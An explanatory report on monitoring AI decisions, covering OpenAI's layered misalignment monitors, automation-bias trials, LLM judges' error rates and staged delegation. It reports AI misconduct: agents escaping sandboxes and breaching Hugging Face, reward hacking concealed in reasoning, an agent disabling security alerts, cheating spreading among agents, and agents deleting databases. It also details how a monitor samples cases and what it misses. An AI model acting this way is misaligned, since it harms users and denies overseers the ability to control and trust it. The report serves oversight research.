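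Respondents could skip questions, and only 31 answered the one about how they evaluated their agents. Of these, 74 percent had people check outputs, 52 percent used automated judges and 42 percent used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, and about three-quarters of those with an automated judge also had people check outputs. The 74 percent therefore includes everyone who used human checking at all, although the abstract describes them as depending "primarily" on it.

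Even if the 31 answers came from a random sample, the true share that relies on people could be anywhere from about 57 to 86 percent. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through events and a course on AI agents, and through professional networks. They describe their results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

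Human reviewers also mostly checked outputs. At one company, an agent recommended fixes for technical incidents and engineers decided whether to carry them out, but their decisions did not show whether the fixes worked. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers. They used user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the agent.

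Teams commonly measured productivity by comparing how long a task took with and without the agent. Here, as in Nevada's unemployment appeals, saving time is not evidence that decisions are correct.

Many companies reduced the need for monitoring by restricting their agents. In the survey, 68 percent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. Some could only read data, and others worked in a test environment until their changes had passed automatic checks. About half served the company's own employees, who can report a mistake to a colleague. The shop could similarly limit its refund agent to drafting refunds for staff to approve, though it would then save less time.

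The ten-step figure may already be out of date. The survey closed in October 2025, and OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that some companies now let agents run for much longer. OpenAI points out that longer runs give agents more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

### Summaries of millions of conversations

A developer with millions of users cannot have staff read every conversation, and users would object if they did. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's attempt to learn from conversations without having people read them. The system uses AI models to group millions of conversations into clusters and describe the general pattern in each. Anthropic compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without revealing who searched.

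Summarising conversations is a good way to discover uses that nobody expected. If thousands of people began asking a general chatbot whether to appeal against a benefit denial, a summary could reveal this even if a list of topics written in advance had no category for it. The developer could then test how good the advice was.

But a summary of conversations covers only what people typed and what the model replied. It could show that many customers ask about refunds, but not whether they got their money back. The common uses Anthropic published also came from the Free and Pro versions of its own chat product, so they would not include a shop's agent running on the same model.

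Rao and colleagues note two limits that Clio's developers acknowledge. Patterns from one AI system may not apply to another with different abilities and users, and more privacy means less detail. For instance, a summary that showed only groups of at least 1,000 conversations would protect individuals well but hide the 20 customers who bought through the partner's website. Smaller groups would reveal more faults, but also more about particular people.

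### What the developer and the deployer can see

In the refund example, where the developer hosts the model, the information would typically be divided like this:

| Information | Model's developer | Shop | Payment company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message and agent's reply | Depends on the contract | Yes | No |
| Model's internal activity | Yes | No | No |
| Change to the model | Yes | If the developer announces it | No |
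| Whether the refund went through | No | If it asks | Yes |
| Customer's complaint | No | Yes | Only if the customer contacts it |

No single organisation sees every step between a change to a model and a customer being wrongly refused a refund. The model's developer may see millions of replies about refunds without learning which were wrong, and the shop may see wrongful refusals rise without knowing that the model changed the day before. This is a realistic worry, because some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed found that newer models could break their agents' workflows, and kept old models running alongside the new ones.

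Sharing the activity records would help, but the law may prevent it. Developers make privacy promises to business customers, and, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues, the records can also contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69 percent of deployed agents retrieved confidential or sensitive data. Some teams had contracts that prohibited the model's developer from training on their users' data.

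Even with names removed, timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify the user, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite. For example, someone who also had a shop's sales data might be able to identify the user from a record of a $180 refund for a coffee machine at 2:07 p.m.

The shop and the developer could exchange information without sharing full records or revealing any customer's conversation. The shop could report, for each model version, how many refusals its reviewers had checked and how many were wrong. The developer could announce each change to the model in advance. However, the shop would first have to measure its error rate, and the developer would need enough reports to tell a fault in the model from a fault in one shop's policy document.

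Some use is invisible even to the deployer. Workshop participants told NIST that employees may ask AI services work questions through personal accounts or devices. For example, if a shop employee pastes a refund dispute into a private chatbot account, the shop has no record of it.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

When a developer uses its own agents internally, it can see both the model and much of what the model does. It also has more money and expertise for monitoring than almost any deployer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a monitoring system that starts with cheap checks and uses more expensive ones on suspicious cases. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains the four layers:

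| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1: AI reviewer | A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2: investigative agent | An agent reconstructs the case and can run code to test the evidence |
| 3: automated investigation | For sensitive work, the system compares the conversation with network logs and other records |

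OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms as a result, and also sends the AI reviewer a random 5 percent of the cases they don't flag. If each case has an independent 5 percent chance of selection, a type of misconduct that the probes always miss has an even chance of reaching the reviewer at least once after 14 occurrences, and a 95 percent chance after 59. This sampling protects reasonably well against a frequent problem but poorly against a single disastrous action. Some of the most sensitive work, including training runs for the most advanced models, goes straight to the reviewer.

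High-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes where OpenAI has enabled paging, and some critical alerts automatically pause the agent's work. This is faster than the company's earlier system for internal coding agents. Tarre (2026) reported in March, in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, that the earlier system reviewed interactions after a session had ended.

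OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the incident began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active. Better detectors alone would therefore not have helped. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses with tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

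When OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new system running, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. The replay is limited evidence, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the system. A live case in September is more convincing. When a model in training found a way onto the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of this kind on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment.

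OpenAI leaves a model's training reward unchanged when a misalignment monitor flags a training sample, because penalising misconduct revealed in the model's reasoning might teach it to continue the misconduct but leave it out of its reasoning. The company has seen agents exploit their rewards while concealing this in their reasoning.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives an example of what internal monitoring can find. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. OpenAI also acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that findings from researchers' work may not apply elsewhere. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that outside reviewers have found gaps in monitoring coverage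 at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Comparing an old model with a new one is also harder for agents than for sepsis scores, because a hospital can run both models on the same patient and hide one score, but a company cannot let two agents refund the same customer. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. For tasks with tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses. The agent may detect inconsistencies in these responses and behave differently.

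OpenAI's system mainly looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. This resembles intrusion detection, with the agent treated as the possible intruder, and it would probably miss an agent that applied an outdated refund policy by mistake. OpenAI's human reviewers do not routinely see flagged cases from outside customers. Where the software supports it, the system can pause the conversation and give the user information to review. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their security teams, although at the shop it is the customer service staff who know what the guarantee covers.

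## Experiments on whether reviewers catch harmful decisions

No matter how an organisation finds suspicious cases, a person or an automated judge has to review each one and decide whether it went wrong. Researchers can test how well reviewers do this by planting known errors.

### Recruiters and bank staff with a biased AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an adding-up task or decided how much borrowed money to pay back, and the professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

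One group of 460 professionals decided without AI. Another 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which one they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

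Neither AI had much influence on any single choice. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Yet this small influence was enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias. A bank manager who saw staff go against the AI so often would probably think human oversight was working, and could discover the reversal only by comparing how often staff selected men and women. In follow-up interviews, participants complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

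A University of Washington experiment found a much stronger influence. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that four of the five were equally qualified and had names and affiliations that signalled their race. Without AI, people chose the racial groups at equal rates, but they followed a racially biased AI up to 90 percent of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026). The influence may have been stronger than in the European result because the equally qualified candidates gave participants little to go on except the AI's suggestion.

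### Doctors with faulty advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, such as when an adjudicator approves a wrongful denial that a model proposed. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

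*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

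Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the recommendations in the faulty set contained errors, so scores on those cases probably fell by about 28 points.

Automation bias may not explain all of this loss. The comparison group received correct advice, so a doctor who recognised a faulty recommendation and ignored it could still score lower than one who got useful help. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the harm from faulty advice from the benefit of correct advice.

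In an older experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Rating mammograms is ordinary work for radiologists, so losing a helpful suggestion is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

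General cardiologists did better in a randomised trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. They worked with AMIE, a medical language model, and reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented facts) in 6.5 percent of its responses. They identified most of the hallucinations, and cardiologists and AI together made fewer errors overall. The 6.5 percent figure excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists missed, because it comes from their own reports. Their task may also have been easier, because a doctor can check an invented scan finding against the scan report but has no similar reference for a wrong diagnosis that seems plausible.

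### What reduces automation bias

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI and a newer ChatGPT model, whose recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. The rating averaged assessments from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both additions together, so it is unclear which helped. The traffic light would fail whenever the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

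The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if this took extra effort or if they already viewed AI favourably. A benefits agency could accidentally discourage corrections if its staff can approve a denial with one click but have to fill in a form to reverse it.

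Adding an explanation to each recommendation is a less reliable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to verify, but can otherwise increase it. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. This takes as long as deciding the case by hand, so the agency could not do it for every claim, but it could do it for the random sample it uses to estimate its error rate. Automation bias would do the most damage in that sample, because reviewers who defer to the model would make its error rate look lower than it is.

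### How well automated judges recognise errors

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured how much an automated judge's accuracy depends on the evidence it gets. Ghafouri took 193 correct records of AI agents doing tasks in a simulated hospital system and made 416 copies with one error each, such as the wrong patient or a dose ten times too high. Six judges, all models with publicly available weights, assessed the originals and the copies separately.

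When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56 percent of the correct records and flagged faulty records at no higher a rate. With the full record of the agent's work, including the hospital system's responses, they caught 84 percent of the errors on average and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the correct records. The agent's written reasoning did not help overall, and it made the judges worse at noticing when an agent had misreported a test result, which was already the hardest error to catch. Some judges described the contradiction in their explanation and still passed the case.

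Medical training did not always make a model a better judge. MedGemma missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while Gemma 3, the general-purpose model of the same size, caught all nine. A rule-based checker complemented the judges well because it caught every case in which an agent had skipped a required laboratory test. Together, the checker and a majority vote of the six judges caught 97 percent of the errors, compared with 71 percent for the checker alone and 87 percent for the vote alone.

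*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM judges were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better with explicit content such as violence. Judges also overlook omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) examined medical answers that a judge had passed but a clinician had found incomplete. In 49 to 77 percent of these cases, the judge's explanation showed no awareness of the gap. Another AI model classified the explanations, so the percentages are approximate.

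A judge can also recognise a problem without anyone hearing about it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an order-taking agent that their own company built for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the automated pass-or-fail check flagged none. Yet in a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about a suspected bug in 125. Most concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation, for which the judge's scoring form had no category, so it recorded nearly all of them under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check never used the judge's scores, so a better model would not have fixed the problem.

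LLM judges can come close to experts when the task is narrow. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge with a structured set of clinical criteria closely reproduced doctors' ratings of AI answers to surgical patients. The paper recommends using such judges to select cases for human review rather than to replace that review.

### Why most flags are false when harm is rare

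Suppose that a judge catches 90 percent of harmful decisions and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. If 1 in 1,000 decisions is harmful, then 100,000 decisions include 100 harmful ones, of which the judge flags 90. It also flags 2 percent of the other 99,900, which is 1,998. Staff therefore get about 22 false flags for each true one. In general, if p is the share of decisions that are harmful:

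false flags per true flag = (false-flag rate × (1 − p)) / (catch rate × p)

If the judge caught every harmful decision, the number of false flags for each true one would fall only from 22 to 20. Halving its false-flag rate to 1 percent would lower that number to 11.

The judge in this example is still useful. Staff who read its flags find one harmful decision in every 23 cases, compared with one in 1,000 if they pick cases at random. As with the hospital alerts, though, staff may start dismissing flags unread. If they dismissed half of the true flags, the judge and staff would catch 45 percent of harmful decisions instead of 90.

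Several studies have measured both rates by comparing judges' verdicts with those of clinicians or other experts. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on real conversations with a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. Clinicians who did not know the judge's verdicts read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six and five others. With only six cases, its true catch rate could be as low as 54 percent. *TherapyGym* (2026) compared a judge with experts in assessing how therapy chatbots handled self-harm and harm to others. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026), three doctors checked a judge that looked for overconfident medical answers.

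The last column below applies the formula to each judge, assuming harm in 1 of 1,000 cases:

| Judge | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases wrongly flagged | False flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 2% | 22 |
| Stamatis and colleagues | 100% (6 of 6) | 0.8% | 8 |
| Ghafouri, Gemma 3 | 85% | 3% | 35 |
| Afrasyab | 100% | 45% | 450 |
| *TherapyGym* | 81% | 44% | 540 |

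All of these judges caught most of the harm, but some would overwhelm staff with false flags. A vendor that advertises only its judge's catch rate leaves out how many false flags the judge raises, which is more important. The two highest ratios probably overstate the problem in everyday use, because those judges assessed difficult test cases and might raise fewer false flags on routine ones.

The choice of judge also affects comparisons over time. Afrasyab tested a prompt that told medical models to check whether they had enough information before answering. The prompt reduced unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points when the first judge scored them, but by 13.1 points when a judge from another developer scored the same answers. An organisation that switched judges between two measurements could mistake the resulting difference in scores for a change in its AI system.

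### Judges that make the same mistakes

Requiring two judges to agree before flagging a decision could reduce false flags. If each judge wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless decisions and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.04 percent of them. In the example above, this would cut false flags from 1,998 to about 40, while still catching 81 of the 100 harmful decisions.

In practice, judges' errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI which of two responses was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means they always err together. With errors this strongly correlated, the two judges in the example would agree on about 1,140 false flags instead of 40, or 13 for each true flag.

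Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The three models had an average correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56)). Ten judges built on smaller, less accurate models had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5. Combining strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, but on one of the two datasets the three strong models alone still had the more accurate majority vote.

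It is less clear whether using a judge from a different developer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference between leading models from the same developer and those from different developers. Both papers found more shared errors among more accurate models, as did *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Better judges make fewer mistakes, but a second judge may therefore catch a smaller share of those that remain.

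Models can also favour their own work. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models favoured their own résumés over human-written ones of similar quality, with a measured bias of 67 to 82 percent. Ghafouri found no such favouritism after accounting for the type of error. The judges in Ghafouri's study compared actions with hospital records, which probably leaves less room for writing style to influence them.

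### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that work in a team can influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, a total that counts an agent again in each round of some experiments. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty automatic test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that just returned the answer the test expected, and required agents to report any task they could not complete.

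When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' earlier solutions, which were labelled "accepted" if they had passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted solution that cheated, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

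A cheat can still influence other agents after a reviewer catches it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the shared file still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the file had already labelled it as accepted.

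The result depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but most experiments used a single OpenAI model. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The study therefore shows how cheating can spread, but not how often it starts in companies' own agent teams.

Errors within such a team are correlated, so a sample of its work is less informative than an independent sample of the same size. Suppose a company reviews 200 outputs, 20 from each of ten agent teams, and errors within a team have a correlation of 0.5. Each team's 20 outputs then give about as much information as two independent ones, by the same formula as for judges, and all 200 give about as much as 19. The company would learn more by reviewing a few outputs from each of many teams. When it finds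 a cheat, it should check the rest of that team's work and warn the other agents before they copy it. Removing the cheat from the shared file might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

The human experiments were short and contained far more errors than most real work. The doctors saw faulty advice in half of their cases, and the radiologists in 12 of 50. An adjudicator who finds one wrongful denial in several hundred files may stop looking carefully. The trial of 44 doctors used one 75-minute session, which cannot show how attention changes over months, although in the trial's registration, which Veeva reproduces, the researchers expected insights "directly applicable to real clinical workflows".

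Real stakes could make people more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies of automation bias, several of which had paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks. Among the seven that gave experts a task from their own work, three found much weaker automation bias and four found none. However, faulty advice still made the doctors and radiologists much less accurate, though they too were experts doing familiar tasks. Real work also adds pressures that can make people less willing to object. In the European study, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

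Tests of automated judges have a similar limitation, because planted errors may be easier or harder to recognise than natural ones. Ghafouri's cases each contained a single error in a fairly short task.

Field evidence could settle some of this, but Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few hiring studies yet compare the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions. A benefits agency could collect its own evidence by occasionally adding a file with a known error to its adjudicators' normal workload, and stopping the decision before it reached a claimant. After a few hundred such files, the agency would know how often its reviewers catch a wrongful denial during ordinary work, and whether they catch fewer late in a shift.

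## How monitoring needs grow as AI systems take more decisions

When an AI system only advises staff, a person makes each decision and may notice if the advice becomes strange. When the system acts on its own, a fault can harm many more people before anyone stops it. A simple formula gives a rough size for that harm:

harm before correction = decisions per day × added rate of harm × days to notice and stop × cost of each harm

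The added rate is the share of decisions that go wrong because of the fault, on top of the usual errors.

### From advice to automatic action

Suppose the benefits agency decides 500 claims each working day and its adjudicators ask the model for advice on 200 of them. A faulty update makes the model recommend wrongful denials in 2 percent of those 200. The adjudicators reject half of these recommendations, so 1 percent of the 200 claims end in a wrongful denial. They complain about the strange recommendations, and after 20 working days a manager has the update reversed. A claimant who objects can reach the adjudicator who handled the case, and on average gets the $300 weekly benefit after two weeks.

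Now suppose the model decides all 500 claims itself. Nobody rejects its wrongful denials, and a claimant who objects has to file an appeal, which takes five weeks. The agency notices the fault only after 60 working days, when successful appeals start to rise.

| | Model advises | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a day that the model affects | 200 | 500 |
| Added rate of wrongful denials | 1% | 2% |
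| Working days to notice and stop | 20 | 60 |
| People wrongly denied | 40 | 600 |
| Cost to each person | $600 | $1,500 |
| Total harm | $24,000 | $900,000 |

The total harm is 37.5 times as large, even though no term more than triples, because the terms are multiplied together. Halving any one term therefore halves the harm. An agency that can't make its model more accurate can still reduce the harm by giving the model fewer claims or finding faults sooner.

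Automation could also shorten the delay. The agency can switch off one model in a minute, but retraining forty adjudicators who have misunderstood a rule takes weeks. The delay grows in the example because the agency removed the people who would have noticed the fault and put nothing in their place.

The formula is only a rough guide because it treats the error rate as constant and every harm as equally bad. During a few weeks without benefits, one claimant could spend some savings while another could lose their home.

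### Decisions that nobody can undo

An organisation can still pay a wrongly denied claimant later. But suppose an AI agent permanently deletes 50 old claim files a day, and 2 percent of these deletions, or one a day, are wrong. Even if staff review every deletion the next morning and catch every error, one file will be lost each day until they stop the agent. A check before deletion that catches only 80 percent of the errors would reduce the loss to one file every five days. Checking beforehand matters even more when one action can do most of the damage, as when coding agents deleted live databases.

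Organisations can sometimes make actions reversible instead of having someone approve each one. If an agency keeps deleted files for 30 days, reviewers have a month to find mistakes. Some actions can't be reversed, such as a payment to a fraudster who immediately withdraws the money, or a dose of medicine that a patient has already taken.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a gradual move from approval beforehand to checks afterwards. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its app prescribes acne treatments to adults in the state. Utah waived its law requiring a licensed prescriber for the duration of the pilot. The service has three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients scan their face and enter their medical history, and the software scores the acne, picks one of eight creams and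 gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy (HealthDay, 2026, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*).

A physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. The app then issues prescriptions itself, and physicians review all of them afterwards until about the 500th patient. After that, physicians check only a sample.

Published accounts differ on the review schedule. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage, which covers 500 patients, and a weekly sample in the third. HealthDay describes weekly reviews of the next 400 patients, then a monthly check of at least 10 percent of prescriptions. A summary of the state's agreement with the company by the law firm Holland & Knight also gives the 10 percent minimum. With a monthly check, a faulty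 prescription could wait four weeks before a physician looks at it.

By the rule of three, if the first 100 cases showed no harm, a harm rate of up to 3 percent would still be plausible. After 500 cases without harm, the limit would be 0.6 percent. Suppose physicians then check 20 random prescriptions a week. A harm that affects 1 in 1,000 patients would appear in their sample about once in 50 weeks, and a whole year of samples would have a 35 percent chance of containing no case of it. If those 20 were a tenth of all prescriptions, the app would harm about ten people in that year.

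Nolla has to meet two conditions to move to the next stage, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The reviewing physicians must agree with at least 95 percent of the app's prescriptions, and the app must not miss any "hard stops", the cases where a patient does not qualify for the drug and a physician has to take over.

The app could pass the agreement test by luck. If physicians would agree with 90 percent of its prescriptions in the long run, there would still be about a 6 percent chance that they agreed with at least 95 of the first 100. Disagreement also does not necessarily mean harm, since two good dermatologists might choose different creams.

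The condition on hard stops is a weak test if few patients should trigger one, even though it sounds stricter. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the exclusions. If only five of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the app caught all five, it could still plausibly miss up to 45 percent of such cases in the long run. If it caught all 25 such patients among the first 500, that upper limit would be 11 percent. The state could learn more by testing the app on a few hundred invented patients who should all trigger a hard stop.

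Physicians who review a prescription also see only whether it looks right, not what happened to the patient's skin. Other parts of the pilot come closer to outcome monitoring. Patients have weekly check-ins, and those who do not improve go to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Nolla must tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours. These reports would probably reveal a harm that patients can feel, such as a painful reaction, much sooner than the sample would. They would work less well if the app mistook another skin disease for acne, because the patient might not know that anything was wrong.

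The stakes are fairly low, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and shops already sell some of the drugs without a prescription. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, called acne "comparatively low risk" in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The same review schedule would be much harder to defend for a drug that could kill 1 in 1,000 patients.

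### Whether reviewers can keep up

Software companies have had to review a sudden increase in AI output, and their records show who checked it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

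Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026 among the 564 developers with at least three active months. AI may not have caused all of this increase. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and allowed for company-wide changes, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold rise. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

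Review capacity grew much more slowly:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share where a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes grew so much that people reviewed more than twice as many as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99 on the table's scale. The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes each month as before and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

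The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. This is useful evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since developers would probably have undone many more changes if most of the new code had been broken. It is much weaker evidence that the code was as good as before, because a reversal is recorded only when somebody notices a problem and chooses to undo the whole change. Developers often write another fix instead, and a security flaw or code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years. He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

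The total amount of harm can also grow while the share stays flat. The researchers estimate that reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold, more slowly than output. In the formula's terms, the rate of harm stayed about the same while decisions per day increased.

This was a single company with unlimited AI budgets. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without detectable AI use, a share that hardly changed from early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this difference disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. A few prolific contributors may therefore account for much of the gap.

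Among people who run fleets of agents, the human review rate fell below 30 percent, which means organisations let more than two-thirds of their changes through without a formal review by another person. The rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before these contributors could have used such agents, so the agents cannot explain the whole difference from other developers. Private code may get more or less review than public code.

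These figures cover programming, where automatic tests catch many mistakes. The best recent figures for AI use in general are still ISACA's, in which 36 percent of respondents said that people approve most AI actions beforehand. The code records suggest that such answers need caution, because a company can require approval while its reviewers approve most changes without comment.

### Human approval for high-stakes decisions

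Human approval works best for a small number of decisions that could do serious or permanent damage, because a competent reviewer can stop the first bad decision. Monitoring afterwards can only limit how many more follow.

Having people review every decision is expensive at scale. If an adjudicator needs ten minutes to check a claim properly, 500 claims a day take 83 hours, or more than ten full-time staff. One person could glance at each claim for a minute, and managers with a backlog will be tempted to settle for that. The agency's staff would then approve every claim while exercising hardly any judgement.

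This is the main objection to relying on approval. In the experiments on automation bias, doctors and radiologists often followed faulty advice even when they had time to think, and overloaded reviewers would probably do worse. The agency could require approval only for the 25 riskiest claims each day. Reviewing them would take about four hours.

### Automated judges at scale

An automated judge can check all 500 claims within minutes and is not affected by fatigue. It is the most practical option when there are too many decisions for people to review and the evidence needed to judge each one is on file. The software company in He and colleagues' study used AI to review most of its code, and quality, roughly measured, did not get worse.

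An AI judge may be cheap to run, but staff still have to investigate the cases it flags and test how many errors it misses. The main objection to using one is that it can make the same mistakes as the system it checks, so staff also need to review a random sample of that system's decisions.

### Staged delegation tied to measured results

Utah gives the AI system more freedom as evidence accumulates. This approach suits decisions that are frequent, reversible and quick to show results, because an organisation can then collect evidence before much harm is possible.

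The formula can help an organisation decide how fast to expand. Suppose the benefits agency needs ten working days to notice and stop a fault, and is willing to risk at most 30 wrongful denials in that time. After 100 clean reviews, a harm rate of 3 percent is still plausible, so the model should decide no more than 100 claims a day (30 / (0.03 × 10)). After 500 clean reviews, the limit rises to 500 a day. After a major update, the model should return to an earlier stage, since the clean reviews covered only the old version.

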